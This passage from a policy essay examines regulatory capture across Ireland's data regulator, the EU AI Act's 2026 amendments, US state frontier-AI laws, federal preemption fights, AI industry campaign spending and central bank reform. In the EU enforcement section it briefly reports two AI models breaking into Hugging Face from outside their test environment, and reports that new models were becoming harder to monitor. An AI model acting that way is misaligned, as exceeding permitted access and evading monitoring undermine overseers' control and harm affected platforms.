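The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, repeated the charge two years later in *5 years* (2023), which calls Ireland the "bottleneck of enforcement". The group doubted that money was the main problem, since the DPC's budget was among the five largest in the EU. According to The Irish Times (2023), the group found that the Board had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases, but only one decision from all other countries combined. The DPC had also closed 83 percent of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution"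 instead of using its enforcement powers.

The three-quarters figure is based on the small number of decisions the DPC had finished. An amicable settlement may also give a person what they wanted sooner than a formal decision would, although it does less to deter the company from treating other people the same way.

Defenders of the DPC can point to its later fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* puts the total since May 2018 at €4.04 billion, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China. TikTok is appealing against that fine. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that Ireland's total is almost four times that of France, which ranks second, and that Ireland imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines.

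But other regulators deserve some of the credit. Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion followed a binding decision by the Board, according to EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). So did fines of €210 million and €180 million, according to EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). Together with the WhatsApp fine, these come to about €1.8 billion, or 45 percent of the Irish total. That total is therefore poor evidence of what the DPC would have done alone, though it might have imposed large fines in some of these cases anyway.

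The DPC also went to court to challenge the Board's order to open new investigations into Meta, and lost in 2025, according to the law firm Maples Group. A regulator might bring such a case to protect a company or its own power, or because it believes the Board has no right to choose what it investigates. At the end of 2025 the DPC still had 53 cross-border inquiries open.

The jobs and taxes that these companies bring to Ireland give its government a motive to favor gentle enforcement. The government also resisted calls for an independent review of the DPC, according to the Council for Civil Liberties. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires action by the companies, and none of this evidence shows that the companies persuaded the DPC to delay a case or propose a low fine. The DPC's fear of losing in court could explain much of the same conduct.

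### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Act, by contrast, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission does so through its AI Office. A developer therefore cannot choose a lenient national regulator by moving its headquarters. The Commission also depends less than Ireland does on any one company's jobs or taxes.

But the Commission also has interests that could conflict with enforcement. It negotiates the EU's trade agreements and promotes the EU's AI industry. It also decides how many people work in the AI Office. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, says in its preamble that the Commission should give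 the office enough money and permanent expert staff, but leaves the amounts to the EU's normal budget process.

The new arrangement also lacks the safeguard that raised the WhatsApp fine. Under the data protection law, German and Hungarian regulators could object to an Irish draft and take the dispute to a board that could overrule Ireland. If the AI Office decides not to fine the developer of a general-purpose model, no board of national regulators can order it to do so. National authorities can ask the office to act against particular AI systems under its supervision, and it must answer within four months, but it may refuse if it gives reasons. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine only after the office has imposed it.

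### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The rules that the AI Office now enforces almost became voluntary. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a draft that would have required every developer of a "foundation model", an earlier name for much the same kind of model, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties.

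Mistral, a Paris start-up founded earlier that year, wanted the EU to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company. The French government hoped that Mistral would compete with the American developers, and the German government hoped the same of Aleph Alpha.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and comply with copyright law, though models that anyone may freely download and modify are exempt from some of the paperwork. The heavier duties apply only to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", who must test for dangers, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model.

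The think tank Chatham House concludes that France and Germany, citing concerns over competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements. They limited the heavier duties to the most powerful models but failed to replace the law with self-regulation. The change mainly helped smaller developers, since the largest American companies remained subject to the strictest rules.

Mistral tried to influence the Act, and the French government took up much of its argument, but it is harder to show that Mistral caused the outcome. French and German ministers had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry, and Italy had no comparable company to protect. The compromise was also not plainly against the public interest, because a rule for the most powerful models may cover most of the danger at a much lower cost.

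### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so a code of practice supplies it. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The code appeared in July 2025, about two months late. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

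A developer that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Chatham House notes that most major AI companies agreed to follow the code but calls it "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The separate workshops gave developers an advantage over other participants, although the experts also needed to know which tests were practical.

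The 2026 amendments weakened the code's legal position in one respect by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. According to their preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company has complied, though developers can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate. Because the code is not legislation, its drafters could also weaken a later version without a vote in Parliament.

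### Companies on the standards committees

Technical standards play a similar part in the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Such systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. The Act requires them to be accurate, robust and open to human supervision, but it does not specify, for example, how many mistakes a hiring program may make.

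The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details by April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the law. A committee with many company employees and consultants among its members therefore does much of the regulator's work. Companies know the technology and, unlike most campaign groups, can afford to send staff to years of meetings.

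This arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, but it has more safeguards. Many companies sit on the committee, along with researchers and some campaigners, and the Commission can refuse a finished standard. But a weak standard would apply to every company that used it, whereas a Boeing designee judged one aircraft at a time.

The standards were late, which became the main official reason for postponing the law. A company that wanted the law postponed could therefore be tempted to drag out the committee's work. But companies that sell high-risk systems also have a reason to want standards early, because without them they must prove compliance in a less certain way. Slow progress could also simply reflect the difficulty of agreeing on standards for a new subject. Committee minutes showing who asked for delays would be better evidence of deliberate delay than the number of seats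 companies hold.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act and related laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, instead made those deadlines the fixed starting dates. This removed any benefit to companies of delaying the standards further, but it also ruled out an earlier start.

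Negotiators had hoped to agree in April 2026, but a dispute over AI in products that other safety laws already cover delayed them, Mondaq reports. They reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun.

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 amendments |
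|---|---|---|
| Obey the Act's eight original bans, such as the ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Obey the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforceable from 2 August 2026, as planned |
| Tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or viewing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Put machine-readable marks on the output of new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
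| Put such marks on the output of systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for separate systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bring public authorities' older high-risk systems into line | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
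| Open a national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Train staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025, to a sufficient level | Since 27 July 2026, only take measures to support their learning |
| Obey new bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Cooley presents the 2030 date for public authorities as a postponement, but the 2024 Act already contained it.

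The original bans, the rules for general-purpose models, the duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes, and the AI Office's enforcement powers all remained in place on their original timetable. Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules, but companies must still register them, with less information. The negotiators also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to test systems for bias.

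The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules could exempt some products for years. Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027. Under the old timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Now, when the rules take effect in December 2027, the company can keep selling it to private employers without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

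Other amendments narrowed the high-risk rules. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The amendments also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's separate law on machines. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028. The level of protection will therefore depend partly on how the Commission writes those requirements.

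### Late standards, competitiveness, US pressure or capture

Missing standards are a good explanation for the postponement, because companies would otherwise have faced legal duties without the technical guidance meant to explain them. National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact for supervising AI, although the deadline had been the previous August. These figures come from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement. Nothing in the news report suggests that companies caused the governments' delay.

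The EU also relaxed the duty to train staff and moved machinery to another law, and missing standards do not explain those changes. Some of the changes fixed real flaws. A machine maker could have faced two overlapping sets of safety rules, and the original definition of a safety component could have covered software whose failure would hurt nobody. The training duty applied to every business that used AI in its work, however harmless the use.

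Concern about competitiveness also played a part. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about stifling growth. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation by October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

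President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The threat may have made the Commission more cautious, but it does not explain the content of the omnibus well. The EU neither postponed nor repealed the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It even extended the AI Office's authority to many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

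The companies that gained most from the omnibus sell hiring software, medical devices and machines, and many of them are European. If special interests captured part of the Act in 2026, these industries are more likely to be responsible than the American AI developers. The dispute that held up the deal in April also concerned regulated products. But showing capture would still require evidence that particular companies obtained particular changes and that those changes left the public worse off. Late standards and unprepared governments are enough to explain the postponement as a whole, but the exemption for machinery deserves closer study.

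### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

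The office had reason to ask. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, operating outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, whether these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

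Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders that month to move, if necessary, from testing models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. In an open letter, they pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

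## US state AI laws, federal preemption and campaign money

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so California and New York have written the main American rules. Many AI companies and investors fought those rules in the state capitals and backed federal preemption, which would override them. In 2026 investors and executives also spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. They won some of these contests and lost others, so the record is a good test of Stigler's claim that a compact, wealthy industry usually gets the regulation it wants.

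### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill required developers to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and hire an outside auditor every year. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

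The original bill also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, leaving only a small board that could update the bill's thresholds. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation, but could seek fines only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

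Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It first opposed the bill, then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, according to the AI Now Institute. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed even the amended version, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would discourage developers from releasing models that anyone could modify, because the developers might be held responsible for what other people did with the models. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company.

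Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions.

Newsom's first objection cannot fully explain his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 required much less of developers, which probably mattered more to him. That preference is consistent with industry pressure, but also with a sincere belief that strict duties were premature.

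### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Wiener wrote SB 53 after a group of experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. All the versions in the table require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, but they differ in most other respects.

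| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the strictest duties | Model cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ operations | Model used over 10²⁶ operations and developer has revenue over $500 million | Developer spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
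| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time allowed for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
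| New protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dedicated public body | Board that updates thresholds | None | None | Office within the state's financial regulator |

Both later bills also lost provisions before the legislatures passed them. California's legislators removed a yearly audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, and New York's removed audits and whistleblower protections. Hochul's changes then cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also added an oversight office, which neither Californian bill had in its final form.

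This is dilution, the mildest of the failures critics predict. The two laws make developers disclose how they address catastrophic risks, but no longer let the state block the release of a model because it is too dangerous. The fines are also small. In California, a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for a single violation. The cuts favoured developers, but legislators may have had other reasons for some of them, such as the weaknesses of outside auditors that Narayanan and colleagues noted.

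### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Preemption normally replaces state rules with a federal one, but this moratorium offered no replacement. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had written her own bill to regulate technology companies, negotiated a shorter version and then withdrew her support. The provision soon fell (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025), with the Senate voting 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

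Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. States introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, according to The Next Web (2026).

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, asked the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The lawsuits are harder to win because Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to contradict. The government can argue instead that state laws burden commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of some pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit that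 Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

Direct political pressure was quicker. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, introduced a bill in 2026 that would have made frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee approved it unanimously. According to The Next Web, the White House then intervened on 12 February and killed the bill. Fiefia and most of the legislature belonged to the president's party, which gave the White House far more influence than it had in California or New York.

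Six months after Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) found that other states were regulating AI more, while Congress had stalled. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but in June, with the midterm elections approaching, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described Congress as "frozen" on AI.

### Who paid for the campaigns

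Investors and executives had begun preparing for those elections in August 2025 by launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws. Two sets of opponents organised against it. The table uses figures from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved.

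| Groups | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and federal preemption |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers |
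| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a political liability |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic said its gift could not go towards elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly by paying for policy work that other donors would otherwise have to fund.

By Gage's count, groups that wanted stronger AI rules had reported spending $44.4 million on races by 6 November, while industry-backed groups had reported $27.9 million. These figures do not support the common description of the contest as rich companies against everybody else. Nor do they support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as quoted in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company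 Spending on Lobbyists*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than $180 million, but that figure covers donations by AI companies and their leaders, including Anthropic's.

The industry may have spent more than the reports show. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, so it presumably spent far more than $27.9 million unless much of the original $100 million was pledges. The Intercept found that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

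Brockman also decided against a second gift of $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. Companies competing for a few hundred scarce researchers may find it hard to ignore them, a limit on business influence that Stigler's theory leaves out.

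### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying is a steadier expense, and the industry has a clear advantage in it. Washington firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is more than all the AI super PACs reported spending on the 2026 races. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent from a year earlier by the Project On Government Oversight's calculation. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

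These sums do not all support the same policies, since Anthropic has often asked for rules that other companies oppose. Most of the lobbyists also do not work for AI developers. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, only 30 percent of whom worked for software and services companies. Many of the others represented health care, media and finance, three of the industries that Ball expected to seek protection from AI. The count shows that these industries lobby on AI, but not whether they have asked for protection.

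### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

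Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so the industry's network got the result it wanted even though its opponents spent almost twice as much. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went to someone with similar views on it. The attack may instead have been meant to warn other legislators that they could be targeted too if they sponsored such a bill. That effect is hard to measure, because a bill that a frightened legislator never introduces leaves no record. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

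### The November midterms

After the primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing candidates who are certain to win may earn a group some goodwill, but it makes the group's success rate weak evidence of its power. White (2026) makes this point about both industries in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*: their super PACs won all the safe races they entered, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

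Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Gage, the network also lost two other competitive races, in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers only the South Carolina race competitive, but agrees that the industry's groups did poorly. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

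The industry's groups did poorly, but the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking its money. All three losers on Gage's list were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First wanted stricter rules, and the Democrats it backed also won while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who beat the Republican backed by Public First. A candidate's party therefore predicts the results much better than their position on AI does.

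The groups that attacked candidates for their ties to the industry targeted 11 in the general election, and all 11 lost. Most were also Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who lost despite the wave, is a partial exception, though something else may have decided his race.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public thinks, because people voted on the industry directly. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But people who object to a large building, its electricity use or its effect on their bills may have no opinion about tests for frontier models. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races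 and ballot measures, and voters can say an issue matters without changing their vote over it.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the winners and will enter the House in January 2027. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption, though Trump would still have to sign it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

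### Did donations kill the federal reporting rule?

The clearest accusation that AI money bought a federal decision came from The Lever, an investigative news site, in September 2026. It concerned a rule the Commerce Department had proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers to report regularly on their largest training runs, security measures and safety test results. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises The Lever's timeline as "money in, regulations out". The table adds several public events to that timeline. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC that supports Trump.

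| Date | Donations | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz explain why they are backing Trump | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order |
| 11 September 2024 | | The Commerce Department proposes the reporting rule |
| January 2025 | A company linked to Altman gives MAGA Inc. $5 million | Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office |
| February 2025 | | Vice President Vance attacks AI safety regulation in a speech in Paris |
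| March 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz give $9 million | |
| June 2025 | Musk gives $5 million | |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman give $25 million | |
| December 2025 | | The government formally withdraws the rule |

The accusation rests partly on the gap of less than three months between the Brockmans' gift and the withdrawal. The Lever also reviewed documents about a pressure campaign by AI companies. According to *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, a French summary of The Lever's report, OpenAI and AI investors had opposed the reporting requirement.

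But two months before the Commerce Department proposed the rule, Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order, which the rule was written to carry out. Trump revoked the order eight months before the Brockmans' gift. Vance then made the government's attitude plain in his speech, saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. The withdrawal in December 2025 looks like the formal end of a rule that had little chance of taking effect after January 2025.

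An official's decision is strong evidence of influence only when it departs from what that official was already likely to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that donations influenced a government's decision about a rule. If the government had a 95 percent chance of withdrawing the rule without that influence and a 99 percent chance with it, news of the withdrawal should raise the observer's estimate to only about 51 percent. If the chances were instead 10 percent without influence and 60 percent with it, the same news should raise the estimate to about 86 percent.

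The alternative explanation is also incomplete, because donors may have helped form the policy before the gifts in the timeline. When Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, they said they had met him and complained about Biden's AI policies. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thinks they mainly wanted access to the president. But wealthy people often give to politicians who already agree with them, in which case the policy attracts the money. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need drafts of the Republican platform and records of who proposed the promise, or evidence that officials had considered keeping the rule after January 2025 and changed their minds.

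In a later episode, in May 2026, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary testing, then cancelled the ceremony after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke with him overnight, according to the newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. This source is weaker than the evidence for the earlier episode, but if its account is right, a gap of a few hours between the calls and the cancellation makes influence much easier to believe than a gap of several months. Trump signed a version of the order in June, so even if the calls did influence him, they achieved only a delay and perhaps a milder text.

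### Why the industry won some rounds and lost others

The number of people whose agreement the industry needed explains much of the pattern. Newsom could veto SB 1047, Hochul could demand changes before signing the RAISE Act, and Trump could revoke Biden's order, each acting alone. Preemption needed a majority in both houses of Congress, so Blackburn's withdrawal was enough to break up a fragile Senate agreement.

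Preemption also had organised opponents, unlike the scattered public in Stigler's account. The moratorium would have taken power from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who have staff and talk to members of Congress regularly. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it. Child-safety groups and musicians also opposed it, because they wanted to keep state laws that protected them. These opponents did not need to outspend the AI companies, because they already had offices and members to mobilise.

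The size of the request also mattered. A ten-year ban on state laws was easy to explain and attracted attention that made it harder to defend, whereas few voters will hear that a committee has removed an audit clause. AI companies were divided too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and funded groups that opposed Leading the Future, so legislators who supported regulation could point to a leading developer that accepted it.

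None of these factors explains every result. Newsom could have vetoed SB 53 on his own, but he signed it, probably because it was much weaker than SB 1047. The federal defeats depended partly on a few senators, and a slightly different compromise might have kept Blackburn's vote.

The industry's federal victories did not give it the freedom it wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised measures worse than anything Biden had proposed. Biden's rule would have required their companies to file reports but would not have let an official take a model off the market.

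## What the cases have in common and where they differ

State AI bills lost several of their strictest clauses, but two passed, and federal attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress. The outcomes of the other six cases range from a treaty that never came into existence to an anti-corruption agency that still operates, but with less independence. The last column of the table shows whether anyone outside the group that distorted the institution repaired some of the damage.

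| Case | Who opposed or bent it | Stage | Means | Did the legal form survive? | Did anyone correct the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy plan, 1946 | The Soviet government; American officials who preferred to keep the bomb | Drafting and adoption | Terms the other side would not accept; the prospect of a veto | It never existed | No |
| Chad's oil revenue law | President Déby's government | Operation, once oil income rose | Loyal appointments, an amended law, a threat to stop exports | Yes, much weakened | Barely: the World Bank froze an account, then settled |
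| Aircraft certification | Boeing and some FAA managers | Operation | Wider delegation, concealment | Yes | Yes, after two crashes |
| Indonesia's KPK | Police, legislators and the president | After success | Criminal cases, a new statute, a staff test | Yes, under the executive | Partly: a court removed the veto on wiretaps |
| US AI testing centre | The White House and rival agencies | Operation | Reassigned work, a halt to publication | It had no statute to lose | Not so far |
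| EU AI Act | France, Germany and Italy; later the Commission | Drafting, then before the high-risk rules applied | Opposition to binding rules, amendments | Yes, with later dates and narrower scope | Partly: Parliament and the Council rejected some cuts |
| US state AI laws | AI companies and investors, two governors, the White House | Drafting and adoption | Lobbying, a veto, negotiated cuts | Two weaker laws passed | Partly: SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047 |

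In these cases, opponents usually kept an institution's name and building but changed its powers, staff or deadlines. None abolished a working institution, although Chad ended its savings fund. An agency's continued existence is therefore poor evidence that it still does its job.

Governments and their officials did most of the damage in four cases: the atomic plan, Chad, the KPK and the American testing centre. Companies mattered most in the Boeing case and in the state capitals, and the EU case falls in between. Safeguards against corporate lobbying alone would have missed the main threat in most of these cases.

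Correction required someone outside the coalition that bent the rules to have both the legal power to act and a reason to use it. Indonesia's Constitutional Court had both, and so did the European regulators who forced Ireland to raise WhatsApp's fine. The World Bank had legal power over Chad's account, but its reasons for using that power weakened as the oil flowed.

Seven cases are too few to test such patterns. *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin, 2007) collected a larger set of attempts to open industries to competition. One contributor, Peter Schuck, offered only one generalisation, that politics pervades both the form and the content of reform. Beyond that, he found a "stubborn singularity" in each case.

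### Limits on rulers and central bank reform

Central banks allow a broader test, because many governments have passed similar reforms and their aim is easy to measure. An independent central bank can refuse to create money for politicians, so independence should lower inflation. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) covers 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, excluding Africa and the former socialist countries. Of the 52, 40 changed their laws.

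They measured limits on rulers using Polity IV, a dataset that scores each country from 1 to 7 on how far its constitution restrains the executive. They averaged each country's scores over the period and put the 25 countries within one standard deviation of the mean in a medium group. That left 19 with strong limits and eight with weak ones.

In countries with medium limits that changed their laws, inflation fell by about 24 percentage points afterward. A few hyperinflations pull up that mean, and the estimate at median inflation is 11 points. The reform had no clear effect in countries with strong limits. It usually had none in countries with weak limits either, though some versions of the test found a fall there too.

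Acemoglu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Where limits on rulers are weak, a ruler can ignore the law, as Robert Mugabe did after Zimbabwe made its central bank more independent in 1995. The law has little left to fix in countries with strong limits, because politicians there have seldom let inflation get out of hand.

David Romer, an economist who commented on the study, put the idea in a compact formula. Suppose a lobby wants inflation of α/β. Let λ, between 0 and 1, stand for the limits on rulers, and let b stand for the weight that normal policymaking gives to low inflation. Reform raises b, and inflation settles at

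π = α / (β + b · λ/(1 − λ)).

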